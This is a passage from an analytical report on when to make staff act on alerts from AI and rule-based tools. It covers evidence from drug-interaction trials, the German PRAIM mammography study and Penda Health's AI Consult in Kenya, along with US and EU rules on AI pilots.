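(1 − p)^n

Setting the probability of a clean sample to 5% and solving for p, the share of responses that are unsafe, gives the highest rate consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, where n is the number of responses audited. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 responses, the highest rate is about 3%. If 3% of responses were unsafe, about one in 20 audits of that size would still find none.

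Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, and clinicians used this version in about 60% of them. With one response per visit, a 3% rate would mean about 18 unsafe responses a day.

To rule out an unsafe response rate of 1 in 1,000, the team would have needed to review about 3,000 responses and find no unsafe ones, or about 4,700 if it found one. At five minutes per response, reviewing 3,000 takes 250 hours. An organisation can therefore measure precision in a few days, but it can rarely review enough responses to prove that serious errors are very uncommon.

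The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe response. If they miss half, the same clean audit is consistent with an unsafe-response rate as high as about 6%. The audit is also weaker evidence about the newer version of AI Consult, which Penda rebuilt in January 2025 to run automatically in the background.

Penda's leaders said the audit was one reason they were confident in a wider pilot. That seems reasonable, because clinicians kept the final decision, Penda reviewed any case in which a patient had an adverse event, and the audit had shown that a very high rate of dangerous advice was unlikely. The audit would not justify a hard stop, because a clinician may then have no way to refuse a harmful recommendation.

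### From trial mode to mandatory action

In the first trial with real users, the company should choose developers at random. Volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic about the tool than their colleagues, so their response would be a poor guide to everyone else's. The company can measure how long people spend on each finding, how many correct findings they act on, and how often they change sound code because of a false alarm.

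Watching people work can reveal problems that they don't report. Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians and treated the first month as an induction period. Staff observed clinicians at every clinic and found that responses were too slow, partly because so many requests were now running at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. In response to clinicians' feedback, Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics didn't offer.

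Once everyone sees the findings, averages can hide local problems. In one study El Arab and colleagues reviewed, false alarms varied with the scanner's manufacturer. Another found clinically important changes in the data that barely affected overall performance. A code reviewer could likewise be precise across the company but poor at the programming language the refund team uses.

Mandatory action is justified only when the tool is precise and people are ignoring correct findings. Penda's early audit found many cases where clinicians had ignored correct feedback they could have acted on. In the earlier example, requiring a response on sensitive work took only 3.4 responses per extra fault fixed, because people had ignored most of the correct advice. If they had already acted on 85% of it, each extra fault fixed would have taken about 41 responses. A company whose developers already follow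 the tool's advice on refund code therefore has little reason to make action mandatory.

When the requirement starts, the main measure is how many faults still reach customers, but it takes a long time to show whether the requirement is working. The tool finds 15 of the 20 faults a year in the refund code. If people fixed 90% of those 15 instead of 30%, the number reaching customers would fall from about 16 a year to about 7. Even with a drop that large, comparing one year with the next would give only borderline evidence, because counts this small vary so much by chance. Meanwhile, the company can have someone re-examine a sample of dismissals and look for delays or work that has moved elsewhere.

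A requirement is easier to roll back if someone has decided in advance what would trigger the rollback. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when organisations had linked it to a response, such as retraining the model, changing which cases it receives or replacing it. A new version of the tool also needs fresh evidence. AI Consult's model is easy to replace because the tool can run on any suitable language model, but a new model may produce different findings from the same instructions. The company can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one stays in force, then compare their findings on the same work.

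### Test settings for rules

Software for enforcing rules often has these stages built in. An audit setting records violations without blocking anything, a warn setting also shows the user a warning, and a deny setting blocks the action. GitLab's "warn" and "enforce" settings correspond to the last two.

GitHub's rulesets control what people can do to a repository's branches. GitHub's *About rulesets* lists three statuses for them: active, evaluate and disabled. Under "evaluate", GitHub records which actions would have broken the rules but doesn't enforce them. According to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, administrators can see a timeline of actions that passed, failed or bypassed a rule. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) describes a dashboard that also charts these results over time and lists the people who bypass rules most often.

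The "evaluate" status counts how many changes a rule would block but not how many of those blocks would be correct, so someone still has to read a sample. The count may also overestimate how many changes the rule will block once it is enforced, since developers who expect a block may fix their work before submitting it. Bypass figures also need careful interpretation after enforcement starts, because the developer with the most bypasses may be careless or may be responsible for code that the rule fits badly.

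### Trial status in law

Some AI systems also have lighter legal duties while they are on trial. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) governs most federal agencies' use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment and assess its impact, among other duties, or stop using it. AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, so requiring someone to respond to a finding does not by itself remove these duties.

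Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) makes "pilot" a separate status in agencies' lists of their AI uses, alongside pre-deployment, deployed and retired.

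The high-impact rules were still in use in late August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies that using AI to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management. OMB does not appear to have replaced M-25-21 by December.

The EU's AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather reliable data and check whether a system meets the Act's requirements (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*). A test that satisfies the Act's conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The testing plan must describe how long the test will run, whom it covers and how the provider will monitor it.

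The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the rules on testing outside supervised "sandboxes" to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The rules had previously covered only the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For a further group of products, member states may allow tests under their own frameworks, with a plan agreed between the provider and the authorities.

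The exemption matters less in December 2026 than it will later, because the main duties for high-risk systems have not started. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Other laws, including those on medical devices, apply in the meantime.

### When a trial never ends

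A trial can become permanent because nobody has to decide anything. The tool works well enough that people would miss it, but nobody has checked it against a standard. Ending the trial would mean either checking it or switching it off.

The American exemption leaves room for this because its conditions require a pilot to have a limited duration but set no maximum. An agency that asks for a waiver from the minimum practices must recertify it every year and publish a summary of the reasons. The conditions for a pilot include neither duty, so an agency that expects to fail the minimum practices has an incentive to keep calling its system a pilot.

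Agencies changed the status of some systems around the 3 April 2026 compliance deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, which exempted them. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact. These changes may have been justified, since an agency that withdraws an untested tool is following the memorandum, but the label alone doesn't show whether staff stopped using the tool.

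FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 disclosed federal uses of AI, most of them in pre-deployment or pilot phases. Because this snapshot includes many new projects, it can't show how many pilots have stalled.

In the EU, an AI system can avoid the high-risk requirements even when it isn't on trial. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems in service before the requirements take effect fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A company could therefore introduce a recruitment tool in mid-2027 and use it for years without meeting the requirements.

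Software teams can forget to switch a rule from testing to enforcement. Xygeni's *Ineffective GitHub ruleset*, the manual for a security scanner, describes a check for rulesets left in "evaluate" or "disabled", which look like protection but enforce nothing. The check also reports active rulesets that privileged users can always bypass. Xygeni sells the scanner and gives no figures on how common either problem is.

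Permanent trial mode, where the tool only gives advice, can still be the right choice if developers already act on most correct findings, or if precision is too low to justify making action mandatory. To make sure this choice is deliberate, the company can give the trial an owner, an end date and a default outcome. For example, it could decide that the AI reviewer will return to shadow mode after six months unless the refund team has labelled at least 20 findings and recorded a decision to keep the advice, require a response or remove the tool.

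## What have medical trials found when staff must respond to an alert?

Most of the alerts in these trials came from fixed rules, not from AI. A typical rule triggers an alert when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. The trials are therefore better evidence on whether requiring a response changes what people do than on how people handle findings from a modern AI tool. Doctors can learn which rule-based alerts to ignore because a rule fires the same way every time, but a language model's mistakes are harder to predict, so its users may have to read each finding. Some evidence on AI itself comes from German breast screening and from the trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics in Kenya.

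### A near-hard stop on a dangerous pair of drugs

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial of a stronger measure, a new alert. Their team gave the alert to 985 clinicians at two hospitals and left 986 with the usual phone calls. Nearly all the clinicians were resident physicians (doctors in training).

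The alert blocked the order and told the clinician that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed TMP/sulfa. A clinician who still wanted both drugs could phone the pharmacy. Clinicians could continue without a pharmacist only by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They gave that reason for just seven alerts. Because of this exemption, the researchers called the alert "nearly" a hard stop.

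The alert appeared 194 times in about six months. After 57% of these alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, which was the response the researchers wanted. In the control group, 148 orders would have triggered the alert, and clinicians did not reorder the drug after 13.5% of them. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who got the alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but this seems to compare adjusted odds. The raw reorder rate was 43% with the alert and 86.5% in the control group, which is still a very large effect for an alert.

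It is based on a small number of people, though. Only 55 clinicians triggered the 194 alerts, for 52 patients, so many of the clinicians must have seen the alert more than once. The desired response was most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. The 10-minute window may also have understated the pharmacists' effect, since a phone call that changed an order half an hour later would not have counted.

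The university's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group got needed drugs late or not at all. One waited three days for TMP/sulfa, and a critically ill patient didn't get the TMP/sulfa needed to prevent an infection. The other two got warfarin one day and three days late. The researchers found no infection or blood clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused. If all four were among the 52 patients whose orders triggered alerts, the alert disrupted treatment for one in 13 of those patients. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether a control group was ethical.

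Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The researchers counted orders rather than cases of bleeding, so nobody knows how many patients the alert protected. The main measure also didn't separate good decisions from harmful ones, since a clinician who gave up on an antibiotic that the patient needed had still made the "desired" response. Because the researchers were looking for problems that the alert had caused, they had no comparable figure for delays in the control group.

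After the trial, the hospitals relied on pharmacists' phone calls again. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and that this was sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV. Strom considered the interaction one of very few that had been shown to matter, but the pair is a poor candidate for a block because some patients need both drugs.

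In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends keeping hard alerts for situations with no alternative, such as when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. For the company with the refund code, the equivalent might be a change that writes customers' card numbers to a log. A developer almost never has a good reason to do that, but an unusual way of retrying a payment might be correct.

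### When clinicians only had to give a reason

Strom's team also ran the randomised trial of alerts against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which raise the risk of bleeding too. The trial took place at the same university's hospitals over an overlapping period, but its requirement was weaker. The registry entry, Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, gives the required response as a "reason for override", so a clinician could keep both drugs without asking anyone.

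Requiring a response to the alert had no detectable benefit. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* reports that clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the 464 alerts that required a response, compared with 28% of the 560 passive ones. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the required response (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Applied to the passive alert's 28%, that interval corresponds to a success rate of about 15% to 35%. An improvement as large as the near-hard stop's is therefore very unlikely, but the trial can't exclude a modest one.

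Clinicians gave up the drug after 57% of alerts when keeping the order usually meant a phone call, and after 25% when it meant entering a reason. The phone call may not explain the whole gap, because the drugs differed and clinicians may have been less worried about painkillers than about TMP/sulfa. Still, much of the near-hard stop's effect plausibly came from the inconvenience of keeping the order. If so, a requirement that is easy to satisfy may change very little, but making it harder to satisfy will sometimes stop people who are right.

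### Written justification for antibiotics

A reason may have more effect if colleagues can read it. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), which covered antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as influenza. The 18-month trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians received education about prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned practices to receive one or more of three interventions, or none.

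The intervention closest to mandatory action was "accountable justification". Clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections saw a prompt to justify it in writing, and the justification went into the patient's chart unless they cancelled the prescription. Another intervention, "suggested alternatives", was a pop-up listing other recommended treatments. "Peer comparison" used no prompt. Clinicians instead got a monthly email telling them whether they were a "top performer", meaning one of those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.

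Inappropriate prescribing fell by about 18 percentage points in the justification group and by 11 points in the control group, so only about 7 points of the fall can be attributed to the justification requirement. With peer comparison, inappropriate prescribing fell by about 5 points more than in the control group. Suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect.

Requiring a written reason helped here but not with warfarin and painkillers, possibly because the reason went into the chart, where other clinicians could see it. Clinicians may also have had little they could honestly write, because antibiotics don't work against most of these infections. A clinician who combines warfarin with a painkiller may have a good reason to enter. Also, Strom's control group saw a passive alert, while Meeker's saw no prompt, so some of the 7 points may come from the reminder rather than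 the duty to justify.

The researchers then removed all three interventions and followed the clinicians for another year, covering 7,489 visits. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the rates of inappropriate prescribing. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates.

| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later | Gap from control at the end | Gap a year later |
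|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

The justification group lost most of its advantage within a year, and its prescribing rate no longer differed significantly from the control group's. The gap narrowed partly because the control group kept improving, but also because prescribing in the justification group rose by 4.1 points, more than in any other group. Only peer comparison still had a statistically significant effect.

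The researchers suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared. The emails might also have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*. Both explanations are guesses, and the clinicians were volunteers from selected clinics. Still, given these results, if the company requires responses in its refund code for a year and then makes them optional, it shouldn't assume that the requirement has trained developers to keep responding.

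The case for mandatory justification also looks weaker in the table. When the interventions ended, the rate in the group with optional suggestions was only 1.3 points higher than in the group that had to justify its prescriptions. Some practices received more than one intervention and the groups started from different rates, so this isn't a clean comparison. But the small difference is a reason to test good advice on its own before requiring staff to respond to it.

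### Reviews of hard stops

In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops and found mostly favourable results. Hard stops improved the process of care, such as whether clinicians ordered the right test, in more than three quarters of the studies that measured it. Bresnick reports in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* that 11 of the 15 studies of healthcare delivery found an improvement in the measure they targeted. Half of the studies of patients' health found a benefit. The successes included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for back pain.

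Only four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which in this review were alerts that clinicians could override by giving a reason. The hard stop worked better in three of them. In one of these, it saved significantly more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth study, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds of alert increased renewals compared with no alert, but the researchers found no difference between the two.

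None of these studies compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients. This is a serious gap, because in the Pennsylvania trial a block greatly changed prescribing but also delayed necessary treatment. Duplicate laboratory tests are also a favourable case for hard stops, since wrongly blocking a repeat test usually causes a delay and a phone call, whereas wrongly blocking an urgent drug may be dangerous.

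Ten studies in the review reported how users felt about hard stops. In three of them, acceptance was poor and clinicians found ways around the alerts. One hospital added a hard stop to a note template to make clinicians record the purpose of chemotherapy. Recording did not increase, and users said they avoided the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert. In the third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced inaccurate and contradictory records.

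These workarounds can be worse than an ignored alert, since a false entry stays in the record and may mislead the next clinician. If clinicians enter a lower number to avoid an alert, the hospital also sees fewer alerts and may mistakenly conclude that the requirement has improved care. A developer could similarly avoid a rule by moving refund logic into a folder that the rule doesn't cover.

When clinicians accepted hard stops, the researchers mostly credited how the hospital had introduced them. Staff had helped design them, and the designers had revised them several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance to how rarely the alert appeared. Powers and colleagues argue that hospitals should involve users throughout and look carefully for possible harms. The favourable results may therefore come mainly from hospitals that took unusual care. Hospitals may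 also be less likely to publish results for an alert that failed.

Reviews of prescribing alerts in general have similar weaknesses. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The share was 89% among non-randomised studies (50 of 56) but 62% among randomised trials (8 of 13), which suggests that weaker designs may overstate the benefit of alerts. Most of the non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after an alert, and only 12 of the 56 accounted for seasonal changes.

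That review doesn't establish that requiring a response is better than giving advice. All four studies that used only passive alerts found an improvement, but none was randomised. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes. Seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage, and one found an increase in infections after surgery.

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, rates the evidence that decision support systems reduce medication errors as moderate and the evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs as low. The studies it covers tended to measure either benefits or harms, in different settings, so the reviewers could not easily estimate the net benefit. They recommend measuring both in the same study, as Strom's team did with the near-hard stop.

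### Tiered alerts and appropriate overrides

If blocks are risky and requiring a reason may achieve little, it makes sense to reserve strong requirements for the most serious alerts. The hospital with tiered drug alerts did this, and its clinicians complied more often than those at the hospital without tiers.

Some evidence also suggests that minor alerts distract people from serious ones. In a review of 137 hospital admissions in which a critical drug-interaction alert for warfarin had appeared, clinicians responded appropriately in only 19.7%. The review found only one factor associated with a poor response, the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. The study was small and retrospective, so it can't prove that the extra alerts caused the poor responses. But it fits the reasoning behind tiers, and it suggests that removing unimportant alerts might help as much as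 strengthening important ones.

To judge whether tiers work, hospitals need to know which overrides were mistakes, but researchers rarely find out. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts that left clinicians free to decide how to respond. The reviews commonly reported how many alerts appeared and how many of them clinicians overrode. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts.

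A hospital that looks only at how often staff override alerts can end up fixing the wrong type first. Ray and colleagues cite a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. AHRQ's reviewers likewise found that whether an override was appropriate depended largely on the type of alert. The remedy also depends on why clinicians override alerts. If they are tired of alerts in general, showing fewer should help. If they underestimate drug interactions in particular, making the severity clearer may be better, because cutting those alerts could hide real dangers.

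Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from a known baseline. The steady decline after three months in the near-hard-stop trial resembles such a fall, but the researchers didn't judge whether each response was right for the patient. Some of the later reorders may have come from clinicians who had learned when both drugs were necessary.

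The four patients in Pennsylvania had problems because clinicians complied with an alert or gave up when faced with it, so a study of overrides alone would have missed them. A company that re-examines a sample of the AI code review findings its developers dismissed should therefore also re-examine a sample of those they accepted.

### Radiologists who had to look again

PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast screening programme, is the closest large medical example of an AI tool that combines trial mode with mandatory action. It followed 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists normally read each scan in the programme. The 119 radiologists in the study could choose whether to use the AI, and 260,739 of the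 women had a scan read with its support.

The AI labelled a scan as normal when it was confident that nothing was wrong. This label was advice, and radiologists could still refer the woman for further examination. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI* explains that if a radiologist had assessed a scan as normal but the AI was confident that it was suspicious, a "safety net" highlighted the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to reconsider, but could keep the original assessment. The AI did not label scans when it was not confident either way.

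Radiologists who used the AI detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Eisemann and colleagues report a recall rate (the share of women called back for tests) of 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without, so the increase did not come from calling back more women. About 18% of the women called back in the AI group had cancer, compared with about 15% in the other group.

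The safety net appeared for 3,959 scans, or 1.5% of those in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of them and rejected the alert for the other 2,882 (73%). The changes led to 541 women being called back and 204 breast cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 19 alerts. Most of the rejections were probably correct, because at most a small share of the flagged scans showed cancer, though the same rejection rate might look like alert fatigue in a study of drug alerts.

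Judging by the detection rates, radiologists found about 260 more cancers in the AI group than they would have at the control group's rate. The safety net's 204 cancers could therefore account for most of the difference. The share may be smaller, because each scan had two readers and the other radiologist might have noticed some of the same cancers without a prompt.

Radiologists also sometimes disagreed with the "normal" label. They sent 8,032 of these scans for further discussion, after which 1,905 women were called back and 20 were diagnosed with cancer. This took far more work per cancer found than the safety net did. But if the hospitals had made the label binding, those 20 women would probably have been told their scans were normal.

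Three features of the safety net may explain why it worked better than many drug alerts. It appeared rarely, and only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Older computer-aided mammography typically marked suspicious areas whether or not the radiologist had already noticed them. The safety net also appeared after the radiologist had formed an opinion, so the AI's judgement could be compared with an independent one. Finally, a second look takes little time, whereas the near-hard stop could delay a patient's treatment for days.

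PRAIM was not a randomised trial, however. Radiologists decided when to use the AI, so the scans they read with it may have differed from those they read without it. Keener or more skilful radiologists may also have used it more often. Researchers can adjust for differences they measured, but not for a radiologist's hunch about a particular scan. PRAIM's researchers ran the study with Vara, the company that makes the AI, and allowed updates to the algorithm during the study, so the results describe several versions of the tool.

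The study also compared using the whole system with using no AI, so it can't isolate the effect of making radiologists reconsider. Perhaps they would have found nearly as many cancers if the AI had highlighted the suspicious areas and left them free to ignore it. A higher detection rate also doesn't necessarily mean better health, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

Randomised evidence strengthens the case that AI can improve screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, which the earlier screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance,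 but the trial established that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. It also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. Like PRAIM, the trial tested AI support as a whole and did not compare a compulsory second look with an optional one.

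## What happened when Kenyan clinicians had to acknowledge an AI's red alerts?

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health. Clinicians can ignore its less serious findings but must acknowledge red alerts before they continue. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe on their own. Two large studies have compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, one by counting errors in the notes and the other by counting patients whose treatment failed.

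### Advice on request

With the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used it in 4% of visits at first and in 47% eight months later. Some told interviewers that they saved it for complex or unclear cases. Using it selectively saves time, but a clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to press the button. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that designers should look for alternatives to tools that clinicians must activate, and Penda's second version runs without a request.

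In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which a clinician had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician made no changes to the notes in response. In 362 visits (25%), the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool.

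The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 67 of those visits (58%). The advice reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in only 118 visits, about 22% of those where the reviewers had found such a risk, and this difference looks like automation bias.

The two percentages may partly reflect something simpler, a reluctance to revise notes. The researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had considered most serious and found that most involved an omission, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, but has to change something to follow good advice about a mistake. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been hurt by the harmful recommendations.

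### How the red, yellow and green alerts work

The second version checks a visit in stages. Each time the clinician finishes a field (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of problems for each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

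Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns, and the clinician sees a bell that they can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem, and a pop-up blocks the record until the clinician has viewed and acknowledged it. The clinician can then change the record or leave it alone. If they change it, the model checks it again and may return a different colour.

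Korom and colleagues give the example of a two-year-old who had been vomiting. The clinician diagnosed tonsillitis, but a blood test also showed anaemia, which the diagnosis didn't mention. The model returned a red alert, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

Penda's requirement is weaker than an act-or-dismiss rule because a clinician who disagrees with a red alert doesn't have to give a reason or consult anyone.

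Penda sets the threshold for each colour in the model's instructions, mostly by giving examples. It made missing vital signs a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also returned red for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians take notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Other alerts were unsuited to the clinics. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

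The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell so that clinicians could see less serious problems without being interrupted. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

Moving the checks to the end of each field and speeding up the responses solved only part of the timing problem. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes late, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so even a fast alert about it could come too late to be much use. Penda coached these clinicians to write notes during the visit and wait for the check before taking the next step, which was a major change for some of them.

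Even with these thresholds, red alerts were common. When the 2025 study began, the model marked at least one part of the record red on its first check in about 45% of visits. PRAIM's safety net, by comparison, appeared for 1.5% of scans.

### The 2025 study of clinical errors

Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to see AI Consult's output. The study includes 57 clinicians who saw it and 49 for whom the tool ran in shadow mode, with its output hidden. It covers visits from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Coaching began on 1 March, after the induction period.

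OpenAI, which sells the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who judged the visits. Several of its employees are co-authors. These ties are a reason for caution, though those physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or even that the study was about AI.

The reported total of 39,849 visits is probably a mistake, though one too small to matter for the results. The paper's two groups contain 20,589 and 18,990 visits, which add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives the first group as 20,859, so someone seems to have swapped two digits.

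A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They made treatment errors in about 49% of visits, compared with about 57% for clinicians without the tool, or one fewer error for every 14 visits.

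The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would normally make a real difference between the groups look smaller, so it can't easily explain the benefit. But it makes the absolute figures unreliable, because a different panel might not have found errors in half of all treatments.

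A more serious problem is that the physicians judged only the notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The physicians counted a missing record of advice or follow-up as a treatment error in 55% of visits with AI Consult and 63% without. Some clinicians may have started giving this advice, while others may only have started recording advice they already gave.

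Better records probably don't explain all of the improvement. Raters found inappropriate medications in 52% of visits with the tool and 59% without it, and clinicians can't remove an unnecessary antibiotic by writing a longer note. But a fuller note can make a prescription look more justified. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

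Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median time with a clinician of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it. If the tool added 3.4 minutes to every visit, avoiding one treatment error would take about 48 minutes of clinicians' time, though that time also helped prevent other errors. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool ran many times, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to alerts.

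The study found no significant difference in how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. About 60% of patients did not provide this information, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of this size. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they felt the clinic had given them what they came for.

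### The "left in red" rate

Penda needed to know whether clinicians acted on red alerts or only closed them. Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of any part of the record was still red. A visit stays in red if the clinician closes the pop-up and changes nothing, but correcting the problem will probably turn the next check yellow or green.

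Shadow mode made the left-in-red rate much more informative by also recording alerts for clinicians without AI Consult, who never saw them. Their rate showed how often a visit would end in red if the tool had no influence.

At the start of the induction period, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the compulsory pop-up had produced little visible change. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and considered them generally good, but OpenAI says clinicians often ignored the alerts because they didn't realise how important they were.

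From March, Penda tried to change this. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached other clinicians every week. Training sessions used real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and which tenth of their colleagues they fell into, and many were surprised by their ranking. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts.

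The reduction in errors also changed between the two periods.

| Type of error | Reduction during induction (95% confidence interval) | Reduction after coaching began (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
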